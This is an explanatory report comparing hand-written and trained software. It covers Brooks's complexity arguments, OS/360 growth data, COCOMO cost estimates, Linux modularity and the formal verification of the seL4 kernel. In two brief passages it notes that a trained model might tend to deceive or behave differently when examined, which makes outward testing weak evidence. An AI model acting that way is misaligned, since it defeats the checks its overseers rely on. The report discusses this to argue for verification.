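# Do learned AI systems escape the complexity limits of hand-written software, and what does that cost in verification?

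## Written programs, trained programs and what it means to check them

A computer program is a set of instructions that a machine carries out exactly. For most of the history of computing, people wrote those instructions themselves. Since the 2010s, a large share of new software has been trained instead. Engineers collect examples of what they want, or devise a way to score attempts, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program does well. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand, and nobody can say what most of them do. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were all built this way.

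In this report, hand-written software means programs whose rules people wrote, and a trained model means a program whose behaviour depends on numbers produced by training. Hand-written software gets harder to build and change as it grows, because the people working on it must understand how its parts affect one another. Training does not require that understanding, so it may produce programs that no team could have written, but no team knows in detail how those programs work. How serious this drawback is depends on what it takes to check a program before anyone relies on it.

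### A spam filter made by hand and from data

Paul Graham tried both a written program and a trained one on a small task, sorting spam from ordinary email. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes about six months of writing rules by hand. Graham would read some spam, notice a habit of the senders, such as a subject line in capitals with eight exclamation marks, and write a line of code to look for it. The early rules worked well. Searching for just the word "click" caught 79.7% of Graham's spam, with 1.2% false positives (good messages wrongly flagged as spam). The last few percent were harder to catch because stricter rules also threw out more good mail, and Graham reckoned that for most users losing a real message is about ten times worse than receiving a spam.

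Graham then took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones and wrote a short program to count how often each word occurred in each pile. If a word occurs b times in the spam and g times in the good mail, its spam probability is

p = (b / number of spams) ÷ (b / number of spams + 2g / number of good mails)

The 2 is a deliberate bias towards innocence. Graham also skipped rare words and kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose p lies furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

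P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ ÷ (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₁₅))

A message with P above 0.9 counts as spam. In Graham's mail, "promotion" had a p of 0.99 and "shortest" a p of 0.047, so a message with only those two informative words would have a P of 0.83 and get through.

This filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail as spam. It also used signs of spam that Graham had not thought of or written rules for. For example, the string "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. When spammers change their spelling to dodge the filter, it can learn the new spelling from fresh counts without further programming.

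Graham's filter only partly resembles a trained model, though. Its numbers come from data, but they are calculated by simple counting, and a person can look up what each one means. Graham thought the method's real advantage was that "you know what you're measuring."

A neural network gives that up. It too starts from messages that people have labelled, the *training data*. The network turns a message into a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, the *weights*, adds up the products, sets negative sums to zero and passes the results to another layer that does the same again. The last layer outputs a probability that the message is spam. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. A formula called the *loss* measures how wrong they are. One common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a spam message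 rated 0.9 likely to be spam gives a loss of about 0.1, and one rated 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. The training procedure, *gradient descent*, moves all the weights a little in that direction and repeats this over many batches of messages. After training, the filter handles new mail without learning further. *Learning Spam*, a paper on filters of this general kind, calls this the classification phase.

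People still choose the training data, the arrangement of the layers and the loss, but not the rules for telling spam from good mail. With several layers, a weight no longer corresponds to a word like "promotion", because it multiplies a mixture of everything in the layer before.

Andrej Karpathy, a neural-network researcher, gave this second way of programming its best-known name in a 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*. In Software 1.0 a programmer writes explicit instructions. In Software 2.0 the programmer states a goal, supplies a rough skeleton (the layers) and lets a computer search for weights that meet the goal. In Karpathy's analogy, the dataset is the source code and training compiles it into a working program. If the program fails on a rare case, programmers add labelled examples of that case and train again instead of editing the code. Karpathy argued that for a large portion of real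 problems, collecting the data is much easier than writing the program. He cited fields where networks had displaced hand-built systems, including speech recognition, translation and the game of Go. In November 2025 he made the stronger claim that training yields programs "that we could never hope to write by hand before" (reposted in Willison, 2025).

Karpathy's 2017 essay acknowledged that the finished networks work well but that "it's very hard to tell how". He expected many fields to face a choice between a 90% accurate model that people understand and a 99% accurate one that they don't. Companies that build today's large models have acknowledged the same problem. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

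### Essential and accidental complexity

Frederick Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986) gives the classic account of why writing programs by hand is hard, dividing the difficulty into two kinds. *Essential* complexity lies in the problem itself: the data, the relationships among them, the procedures, and how all of these fit together. *Accidental* complexity comes from the tools, such as clumsy languages, slow machines or too little memory. In the spam filter, deciding what to do with a message that comes from a friend but reads like an advertisement is part of the essential complexity, while fitting the table of words into a small memory is part of the accidental complexity.

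Brooks thought the essential complexity of a program "increases much more than linearly" with its size. Programmers merge any two similar parts into one, so a larger program has more different parts, whereas a larger building mostly has more of the same ones. These parts also interact, and while 10 parts can interact in 45 pairs, 100 parts can interact in 4,950. Brooks traced many familiar problems to this growth, from misunderstandings between team members to new functions with unforeseen side effects. The essay argues for this growth without measuring it, though figures exist for projects such as OS/360, the IBM operating system whose development Brooks had managed in the 1960s.

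Brooks's forecast depends on how much of the effort in software is accidental work. If that share is *a*, a perfect tool that removed all of it would leave 1 − *a* of the effort, so the work would go 1/(1 − *a*) times faster. If *a* is one half, the gain is twofold. A tenfold gain needs *a* to be at least nine tenths. Brooks believed that better languages and faster access to computers had already removed most of the accidental work, and concluded that no single invention would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. He expected artificial intelligence to disappoint too, because he thought the hard thing about software was "deciding what to say, not saying it".

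The arithmetic holds, but the accidental share of the work is uncertain, as Dan Luu points out in *Against essential and accidental complexity*. Brooks returned to the question in 1995 and put that share at about half or less, adding, "It is my opinion, and that is all". He agreed that measurement could in principle settle it, but offered none. Luu also doubts that anyone could know such a bound in advance, because tasks with enough friction never get attempted and so never enter the estimate. In the late 1990s, for instance, Microsoft's Windows 2000 team of 1,400 developers could merge only about 100 changes on a good day because it lacked tools that later became ordinary. Luu guesses that the essential share of some recent data-analysis work was below 1%.

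That guess is also one programmer's impression, drawn from work in which software libraries already supply most of the hard ideas. *Out of the Tar Pit*, a paper on complexity in large systems, keeps Brooks's distinction but denies that most of the remaining complexity is essential. How much of it is essential is therefore still a matter of opinion. None of these critics disputes Brooks's other claim, that a program's complexity grows faster than its size. In 2020, Luu thought that a much better version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, might speed programmers up considerably. AI systems that write ordinary code have since put Brooks's bound to a harder test than any tool his 1986 essay considered.

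### What a specification is

Checking a program requires knowing what it should do. A *specification* states exactly what a system must and must not do. *Verification* means producing evidence that the system meets its specification.

Brooks thought specification was the hardest part of building software, because clients do not know what they want until they have tried a version or two. Spam, for example, has no exact definition, and one person may want a newsletter that another considers spam. Graham's solution was to give each user two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, and to use that person's choices in place of a definition. Training does this on a much larger scale, with labelled examples and a loss function replacing the specification. They specify exactly what the system should do on those examples, but not what it should do on other inputs.

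A specification can be useful without being complete. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra accused programmers of confusing "exact" with "complete". Nobody can define spam, but the rule "never discard a message from an address the user has written to" is exact, and a programmer can guarantee that a spam filter follows it.

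The word "verify" also has a looser meaning, which can cause confusion. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes Karpathy's later writing, in which Software 1.0 automates what people can specify and Software 2.0 automates what they can verify. Verifying here means scoring an attempt automatically, such as by checking whether a model won a game or matched a label, so that the model can be trained through repeated attempts. Such a score measures one attempt, whereas evidence that a system meets its specification has to cover attempts that nobody has made yet.

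### Proof, testing and understanding

A *formal proof* is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a property holds for every input the specification permits. No other method covers cases that nobody has thought of. But a proof needs an exactly defined property, and "is spam" is not one. As Brooks noted, even a perfect proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and proofs take so much work that only a few substantial programs had been verified this way by 1986.

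Proofs also rest on assumptions about the machine. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug in binary search, a routine of about a dozen lines that finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle and discarding half. Jon Bentley tested the version in his textbook *Programming Pearls* and gave a proof of it on paper, but it had a bug that lasted two decades. To find the middle, the program adds two positions and halves the sum, and the proof assumed that integers have no size limit. A standard integer in Java stops at 2³¹ − 1, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number, so the program can crash on a list of about a billion entries. Bloch had put the same mistake into Java's own library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. One of the corrections he then published, for C and C++, was not guaranteed to work either.

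Testing means running the system and looking at the results. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore only sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on that line, points out that there are exceptions, since a tester can try every input if a function has few enough. Systems with more components are also less likely to be correct. If each of N components is correct with probability p, Dijkstra put the chance that the whole is correct at roughly pᴺ, which is about 37% for 1,000 components at 99.9% each.

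Engineers still rely on testing, and Luu defends the practice in *Testing v. informal reasoning*. Luu worked for seven and a half years at a processor company that depended mainly on tests, and recalls only two bugs that customers found, one of them a manufacturing fault. This is one person's memory of one firm, but a great many chips do work. Luu argues that engineers can often learn something about neighbouring cases from one test, and that good tools exploit this by grouping inputs that affect the system in similar ways. This argument is closer to Dijkstra's view than it looks, since a tool that groups similar cases already uses knowledge of the system's internals. Generalising from one case to its neighbours is riskier for neural networks. Karpathy's 2017 essay mentioned adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that cause a network to make serious errors.

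Many trials can give a failure rate, but only for cases like those in the trials. Graham's figure of fewer than 5 misses in 1,000 is one such rate. It held for his mail in 2002, and he expected spammers to adapt.

Dijkstra's remedy was to look inside the program instead of treating it as a black box. Someone who knows how it is built can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must. The argument stays short only if the reader can consider the program's choices separately. Ten yes-or-no choices then make 20 cases, compared with 1,024 if they affect one another. Dijkstra therefore wanted programmers to write only "intellectually manageable" programs and to develop the argument for correctness alongside the code.

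People reason badly, and some hand-written systems are too complex for them to understand anyway, even though people wrote every line. Luu says that for decades no human has been able to understand a modern high-performance processor well enough to judge informally whether it is correct.

With trained models the difficulty starts earlier, because gradient descent lowers the loss without favouring a structure that people can follow. Researchers have to work out the structure afterwards, in a field called *interpretability*. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people needed a few hours to understand what the company's method showed about a prompt of tens of words, and that the method captured a fraction of the computation. Amodei gives a reason to want this knowledge that Dijkstra never had to consider. A model's outward behaviour is poor evidence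 of whether it tends to deceive, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists.

### The argument in five steps

These pieces fit together into an argument about what training saves and what it costs:

1. The cost of hand-written software grows faster than its size, because people must understand how the parts interact.
2. Training a model does not require that understanding. It requires data or a score, a skeleton and computing power.
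3. Trained models can therefore exceed what people could write.
4. Checking any system takes a specification with a proof, or an understanding of how the system works, or a very large number of trials.
5. So the understanding that the makers skipped in building the model falls due when somebody has to check it.

The "or" in step 4 matters because the kind of check needed depends on the use. Where trials are easy to run and a known failure rate is good enough, as with spam, a trained model may pass its check without anyone learning how it works. Where failures are rare and disastrous, or where the model might behave differently under examination, trials are less informative and checkers have to rely more on proof or understanding. Step 5 also leaves open how much work verification takes. The O'Reilly article suggests that verifying language models might prove harder than training them, in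 which case verification would take more work than training saved. A weaker reading is that checkers need to understand only the few parts of a model that matter for a given use. The work is done only if somebody insists on it, and a company that releases a model unchecked may leave its users to find the faults.

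## IBM's OS/360 and the rising cost of large hand-written systems

In April 1964 IBM launched System/360, a new family of computers. Its main operating system, OS/360, started users' programs and shared memory, disks and printers among them. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) reports that OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, and that more than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, including writers, machine operators and secretaries. It also reports that IBM delivered the system late, at several times the estimated cost, and that it needed more memory than planned. Customers still adopted it widely, and by 1974 Brooks judged it "quite reliable".

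Keeping people informed was a large job. Every programmer had a copy of the project workbook, a loose-leaf file of all the documentation. Within six months it was about five feet thick, and everyone had to file about 150 pages of changes by hand each day. Brooks's team then moved it to microfiche (small sheets of film), which saved a million dollars.

Testing also took a lot of time. Brooks's rule of thumb gives a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing. Few of the projects he examined had planned to spend half their time on testing, but most did. Pieces that work alone may fail together, so testers also have to try them in combination. On OS/360, the test computers sat idle for months, then all 16 filled up when everyone started debugging at about the same time. Even after this testing, the system did not perform very well until several releases after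 the first.

### Communication links and Brooks's law

Brooks thought that large projects have different problems from small ones because many people have to share the work. Suppose that everyone on a team must coordinate with everyone else. Each of the n people has n − 1 colleagues, and multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of links is

n(n − 1)/2

A team of 5 has 10 links between pairs of people, a team of 50 has 1,225 and a team of 500 has 124,750. If each link took five minutes of a person's week, someone on the team of 5 would spend 20 minutes a week on coordination. On the team of 50 it would be about four hours, and on the team of 500 nearly 42 hours, which leaves no time for programming.

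Newcomers also need training, so hiring may not rescue a late project. In Brooks's example, a manager expects three people to finish a 12-person-month job in four months, but they take two months to reach the milestone due after one. If the rest of the estimate is sound, nine person-months of work remain and two months are left. That requires four and a half people, so the manager hires two more. One of the original three spends the next month training them, while the other two do two person-months of work. That leaves at least seven person-months of work for five people to do in one month. Splitting the job five ways instead of three also wastes some finished work and adds testing. The project ends up as late as if nobody had joined.

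Brooks's law generalises this: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks said he was "oversimplifying outrageously" when he stated it, and he ran OS/360's development for only about a year, according to The Shape of Code's *Rereading The Mythical Man-Month* (2023). A later study of open-source projects by Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer gives the law some support. It found that productivity falls as teams grow, according to the blog post *Software diseconomies of scale*.

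Real teams avoid most of the 124,750 links by dividing the work. If 500 people form 50 groups of ten, each group has 45 internal links, for a total of 2,250. If the 50 group leaders all coordinate with one another, that adds 1,225 links, bringing the total to 3,475, less than 3% of the full number. The saving depends on people in different groups rarely needing to talk. Brooks thought a tree of groups was a barely passable approximation of who needs to talk to whom, which is why large organisations add committees and task forces that cut across it.

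A small team would avoid the problem but would be slow. Brooks imagined ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, with another sevenfold gain from fewer people to coordinate. They would still have needed ten years to write OS/360.

Coordination between people explains only part of the cost. Brooks cites a study of programmers working alone, in which a program half the size took less than a quarter of the time. He also gives figures for nine large systems from Joel Aron, a manager at IBM. Programmers produced about 10,000 instructions per person-year where the parts of a system hardly interacted, and 1,500 where they interacted a lot. Brooks found similar figures from Bell Laboratories, but was unsure whether complicated programs needed more people or having more people slowed the work.

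### What it took to change OS/360

IBM kept correcting and extending OS/360 after its release. Brooks estimated that each repair to a program has a 20 to 50% chance of introducing another defect. Call that chance q. If programmers repair each new defect at the same risk, one original defect leads on average to

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

repairs. That is 1.25 repairs when q is 20% and two when it is 50%, and the number grows without limit as q approaches 100%. To catch a *regression*, something that worked before a change and fails after it, programmers should in theory rerun every earlier test after every repair. Brooks called this very costly.

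Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, measured how OS/360 changed over 21 releases. They counted its *modules*, the separate units of code from which IBM assembled the system, and the share of them that programmers handled during each release. With R as the release number, the average trends were

modules = 760 + 200R

share handled = 0.14 + 0.0012R²

By these formulas, the system grew from about 960 modules to about 4,960, and the share of modules that programmers handled in each release rose from 14% to 67%. Each release added about 200 modules on average, but programmers handled about 700 modules in release 10 and about 3,300 in release 21.

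The formulas smooth over a lot of scatter in data from only 21 releases. The share of modules handled is also a crude measure of complexity, as Belady and Lehman admit, because it depends on both the state of the system and the kind of work IBM chose to do. The pace of work was steadier, at about 11 modules a day despite new tools and changes in staffing. Releases therefore came further and further apart as they involved more modules. *The Characteristics of Large Systems* reports steady rates for several other systems too, though at different levels.

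IBM ran into trouble when it tried to grow OS/360 faster. Three releases added more than about 400 modules each. One was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two were very late and performed disappointingly. After one of them, release 20, IBM split the system into at least two systems.

Belady and Lehman summed up their findings in three laws. First, a system in use keeps changing until replacing it becomes cheaper. Second, its disorder increases "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it", a law later known as Lehman's law of increasing complexity. Third, its growth looks erratic from one release to the next but follows a smooth long-run trend. Programmers can hold disorder down by restructuring the code and keeping its documentation accurate, but this work brings no quick benefit, so managers tend to put it off.

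One of their models goes further and gives a maximum size. Suppose a team works h hours a month. Each hour of work creates F errors, each module produces another D errors a month, and each error takes T hours to repair. With m modules, repairs take T(Fh + Dm) hours a month. Growth stops when repairs use up all the hours, which happens at

m = h(1 − FT)/(TD)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team works 10,000 hours a month and each repair takes 10 hours. If 0.02 errors arise per hour worked and 0.5 per module each month, the team can keep up with repairs on at most 1,600 modules. Doubling the hours doubles the limit to 3,200, provided that the new people work as well as the old ones, which Brooks's law gives some reason to doubt. If the owner later cuts the team, the system may be too big for those who remain, in which case errors will accumulate.

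"Large systems that have been modified end up harder to modify," the economist Robin Hanson says in Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, an account of a 2025 interview. He thinks owners eventually throw such systems away, and that very few last 40 or 50 years without a complete rebuild. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he divides a system into *content*, which people can add or change without disturbing the rest, and *architecture*, which is everything else. He says that the more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture becomes to change. Hanson thinks systems that learn have this problem too. *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, also on Overcoming Bias, lists machine-learning systems among the things that age, along with firms, brains and empires, because training a system in one field usually makes a very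 different one harder for it to learn.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees. In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, Lemire (2015) argues that old programs fail because people stop updating them while the systems around them change. Hanson replied that Lemire's examples of large, long-lived systems seem never to have changed their core architecture. Hanson may be right, but his reply makes his claim hard to test, because any system that lasts can be described as one whose architecture happened to suit its problem. The OS/360 figures support the weaker claim that changes to a system affect more and more of it as it ages.

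### How much more a larger program costs

Project managers have formulas for estimating what a program of a given size will cost. One of the best known is COCOMO II, from the University of Southern California. USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives it, for an average project, as

effort = 2.94 × size^E

with effort in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. An exponent E above 1 means a *diseconomy of scale*, in which each line costs more as the program gets larger. The manual calculates E as 0.91 plus a hundredth of the sum of five ratings. These cover how familiar the product is, how flexible the requirements are, how early the team settles the architecture and the main risks, how well people cooperate, and how mature the organisation's working methods are. At the middle ("nominal") setting the ratings add up to 18.97, so E is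 1.0997, or about 1.10.

A program of 10,000 lines then takes 2.94 × 10^1.10, or about 37 person-months, and a program of a million lines takes about 5,850. The larger program is 100 times as long but takes about 158 times the effort, so each of its lines takes about 58% more effort to write.

That increase is modest, but it depends heavily on the exponent. Brooks reported two early studies from the System Development Corporation, a software company, that put the exponent near 1.5.

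| Exponent | Source | Effort when size grows 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | COCOMO II, best ratings | 66 times |
| 1.10 | COCOMO II, nominal ratings | 158 times |
| 1.23 | COCOMO II, worst ratings | 283 times |
| 1.5 | Early studies in Brooks | 1,000 times |

The USC Center for Software Engineering fitted the constants to the sizes and recorded effort of 161 projects, and advises organisations to adjust at least the 2.94 using their own records. In the manual's example of an average 100,000-line project, the exponent is 1.15. According to the manual, effort grows faster than program size mainly because of communication between people and the work of fitting parts together. Managers can control some of the five ratings, and when all five are at their best, larger programs take less effort per line than smaller ones.

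Other researchers have found such economies of scale in practice. Jørgensen and Kitchenham, in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, cite a survey of 12 studies with exponents from 0.66 to 1.49, eight of them below 1. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. In their model, productivity rises with project size up to a most productive size, then falls. The rise makes sense if small projects have fixed costs, such as setting up tools, that bigger ones can spread over more code.

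*A Field Study of Scale Economies in Software Maintenance* reports that maintenance can also show significant economies of scale, based on projects at a large financial company. In an earlier version of the work, Banker, Slaughter and colleagues estimated that the most productive project size was larger than that of 90% of the projects in the sample, and they suggested grouping small changes into larger releases. Project size here means the size of the change, not the size of the system being changed, so the finding is compatible with Belady and Lehman's observation that changes become harder as a system ages.

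The exponents may also mislead. Researchers usually find them by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of effort and size, predicting effort from size. Jørgensen and Kitchenham also fitted the same data the other way round, predicting size from effort. If effort depended exactly on size, one slope would be 1 divided by the other, but with scattered data the two slopes multiply to r², the square of the correlation. For example, if the logarithms are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.9, both slopes are 0.9. The first fit then suggests an economy of scale, because effort grows more slowly than size, while the second suggests a diseconomy, because size grows more slowly than effort. Jørgensen and Kitchenham found such contradictions in several of ten data sets. They argue that in studies reporting economies of scale, effort may in fact have grown in proportion to size or even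 faster.

This is also a reason to treat COCOMO's exponent of 1.10 more as a planning aid than as evidence of a law. Comstock, Jiang and Davies (2011), in *Economies and diseconomies of scale in software development*, found no consensus on whether economies or diseconomies of scale are the general rule.

### Linux and modularity

Linux, the core of an operating system used on devices from phones to supercomputers, is far larger than any system in these studies. It passed 20 million lines of source code in mid-2015 and 40 million in early 2025, according to Leemhuis, in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. Version 7.2 has about 43.2 million lines, according to sk, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. Linux Pro Magazine noted in July, in *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026), that the total has risen even though developers have removed several old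 drivers. Linux has grown by roughly two million lines a year for over a decade, with no sign of the slowdown that Belady and Lehman saw in OS/360. Feitelson, in *Perpetual Development*, treats such growth as the system's normal life cycle, in which developers add new functions while maintaining the versions already in use.

These totals include comments and blank lines, which COCOMO leaves out, and they don't measure the cost per line. But they show that hand-written systems have no fixed limit anywhere near the size of OS/360.

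Much of the explanation is *modularity*, which means dividing a program into parts that depend on one another only through a few agreed connections, called *interfaces*. More than half of the Linux code consists of drivers, each of which lets Linux operate a particular device. Someone writing a printer driver needs to know how drivers connect to the core of Linux, but not how the driver for a network card works. If 1,000 drivers each connect only to the core, there are 1,000 connections to get right, compared with 499,500 if every driver could affect every other. Adding a driver to the modular system takes about the same amount of work whether it already has 100 drivers or 10,000.

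In the early 1970s the computer scientist David Parnas proposed organising whole projects so that each programmer was shielded from the details of everyone else's parts. Brooks objected in 1975 that this requires complete and precise definitions of all the interfaces, and called depending on them "a recipe for disaster". He conceded in the 1995 edition of his book that Parnas had been right. But modularity still depends on good interface definitions. An interface is a small specification that somebody has to work out before others can rely on it, and a mistake in it can affect every part that uses it.

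In Hanson's terms, drivers are content and their shared interface is architecture, so Linux's large share of driver code fits his theory quite well. Linux dates from 1991 and has not yet reached the age at which he expects systems to need a complete rebuild. Changing the shared interface could still mean changing thousands of drivers.

The evidence shows rising costs but no absolute limit on size. Belady and Lehman's maximum size applies only to a fixed workforce, and their measurements of OS/360 suggested that growth slows but never stops. Costs rise steeply where parts interact heavily, as in OS/360's later releases, and perhaps not at all where people can add parts independently. The cost may still become too high for any given owner, and Brooks's law suggests that spending more will not always lead to earlier delivery.

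The argument for training begins with the claim that the cost of hand-written software grows faster than its size, which is therefore true of many systems but not all. It depends largely on whether people can divide the problem into parts and define exactly how the parts connect. They can for printers and network cards. Nobody has found a comparable division for recognising a face or translating a sentence, and training has an advantage there that has little to do with the number of lines of code.

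## Proving an operating-system kernel correct, by hand and with AI agents

Few substantial programs had a formal proof when Brooks wrote in 1986. The best-known example since then is seL4, a *kernel*, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. A mistake in a kernel can crash the whole machine or let an attacker take it over. Researchers at UNSW Sydney and NICTA, an Australian research institute, built seL4 and in 2009 finished a computer-checked proof about its code. In 2026 two MIT researchers proved theorems about another kernel in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs.

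### Refinement

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code *refines* an *abstract specification*, meaning that the code does only what the specification allows. The specification describes exactly what each operation should do, but not how.

For a toy example, suppose a kernel keeps a list of programs waiting to run. The specification treats the list as a set S. The code stores it in an array a, and n counts the entries in use.

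```
Specification
  add(p):  put p into S
  take():  remove any one program from S and return it

Code
  add(p):  if p is not among a[0] ... a[n-1]:  a[n] = p;  n = n + 1
  take():  n = n - 1;  return a[n]
```

The specification allows any program in S to be removed, so the code may remove them in any order. The two descriptions match when S contains exactly the programs in a[0] to a[n−1] and no program appears there twice. The proof has to show that each operation preserves this match. Adding a new program puts it in both S and the array, and adding one that is already there changes neither. When the code removes the last entry, that program is in S, so the specification allows the choice. No other entry holds that program, so the remaining entries match what is left of S. Both descriptions start out empty, so they match after any number of operations.

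If the programmer had forgotten the check in "add", adding program 7 twice would put two 7s in the array but only one in S. After one "take", S would be empty and the array would still hold a 7, so the proof would fail. The toy code also doesn't stop the rest of the kernel from taking a program from an empty list or adding one to a full array. A complete proof would have to show that neither ever happens, or the specification would have to allow for both.

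An *invariant* is a condition that every operation must preserve, such as "no program appears twice". The seL4 team proved more than 150 invariants, many of which involve several parts of the kernel at once.

The team used an intermediate description, the *executable specification*, to connect the abstract specification to the C code. For example, the abstract specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready. The executable specification adds a rule for choosing one, based on priorities and taking turns, and the C code carries out that rule efficiently. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract one. They wrote these proofs in Isabelle, a *proof assistant*, a program that helps people build a proof and checks every step.

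The proof covers anything the programs running on seL4 might do, including deliberate attacks. If its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, gets stuck in an endless loop or uses an invalid memory address.

Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144, many of them simple slips. For example, the code checked for 0 to see whether any device needed attention, but the hardware used 255 to mean that none did.

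### What the seL4 proof assumes

In 2009 the team assumed, without proof, that five things worked correctly: the C compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. Researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the machine code against the C code. They also proved that seL4 can stop programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission.

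*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes other remaining gaps. The proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and they assume that the assembly and start-up code are correct. They do not rule out one program learning another's secrets by timing its actions. A faulty chip, or one that an attacker has physically disturbed, can break any of the guarantees.

Some practical evidence supports the assumptions. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a US military research programme that put seL4 on the mission computer of an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Security testers received full control of a Linux system running on seL4 but could not break out of it to affect the rest of the aircraft. The same testers had successfully attacked the programme's baseline vehicles.

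### What it cost

The kernel took about two person-years to build. Published figures for the proof differ because they include different things.

| Figure for seL4 | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 2.2 person-years | Designing and writing the kernel, with a prototype |
| 11 person-years | Proof work specific to seL4 |
| 20 person-years | The same proof work, plus 9 person-years on tools and reusable libraries |
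| About 25 person-years | The whole project, including research and documentation |
| 200,000 lines of proof | All proof files, including libraries and automatically generated proofs |
| 165,000 lines of proof | Only the proofs that people wrote by hand |
| Under $400 per line of code | Design, code and proof, without one-off tools and libraries |

The total of 25 person-years comes from *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The count of handwritten proof comes from *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post criticizing papers that quote the larger figures without explanation. The price per line comes from an earlier post on the same blog, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). The remaining figures are from Klein and colleagues.

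Proving seL4 therefore took about five times as much work as building it, or nine times as much if work on the tools is included. The comparison with ordinary software depends on what seL4 is measured against. The 2016 post found that seL4 had cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* puts the gap with good ordinary engineering at about a factor of five.

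Makers of highly secure software already pay a lot for conventional certification, in which outside evaluators examine the design and the tests. The seL4 team's own sources give different prices. Klein and colleagues quote a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4, while Trustworthy Systems gives $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. Even the lower figure is more than twice the cost of building and proving seL4, and certification gives weaker evidence than a proof.

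Researchers often compare projects by dividing lines of proof by lines of code, which gives about 19 for seL4's handwritten proofs. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* argues that this ratio means very little, because it ignores how much each proof establishes. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, a weak specification might require only that the result be in order and have the right length. A function that ignored the numbers it was given and returned 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, would pass. A better specification also requires the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Proving this as well makes the proof longer, even though the code is unchanged.

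### A kernel designed for proof

The seL4 team planned for the proof from the start, and their most important choice was to keep the kernel small. seL4 is a *microkernel*, so it does only what needs full control of the hardware. It divides up memory and processor time and passes messages between programs. File systems and nearly all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, so the proof doesn't have to cover them. Heiser puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines today, compared with more than 40 million for Linux.

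The team also limited how much could happen at once. Suppose a piece of code does A and then B. If a device can interrupt between them, A has to leave everything in order for the code that handles the interrupt, and that code has to leave everything in order for B. If interrupts can happen anywhere, the proof has to consider them at every step. seL4 mostly ignores interrupts while it is working and checks for them at a few chosen points. It also runs on one core, so no other processor can change its data halfway through an operation.

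The programmers avoided some features of C that are hard to reason about, such as jumps to arbitrary places in a function. They first wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a language that makes it easier to see which data each function changes, and then rewrote it by hand in C for speed. Klein and colleagues believe that the prototype saved work overall. The main speed test for a microkernel is how fast it passes a message between programs. An optimised version of seL4 took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a rival with hand-tuned assembly code, but the proof did not yet cover that version.

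Dijkstra wanted programmers to develop a program and the argument for its correctness together, and seL4 is a large example of that approach. Its success therefore doesn't show that anyone could have proved an existing kernel correct with the same effort.

### How proofs grow

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues looked for a way to predict the length of a proof. They analysed seL4 and two other large projects, which together contained 15,018 lemmas (smaller results used to prove a main theorem) and about 215,000 lines of proof. Proof length grew with roughly the square of the size of the statement being proved. In earlier work, they had found that effort grows in proportion to proof length.

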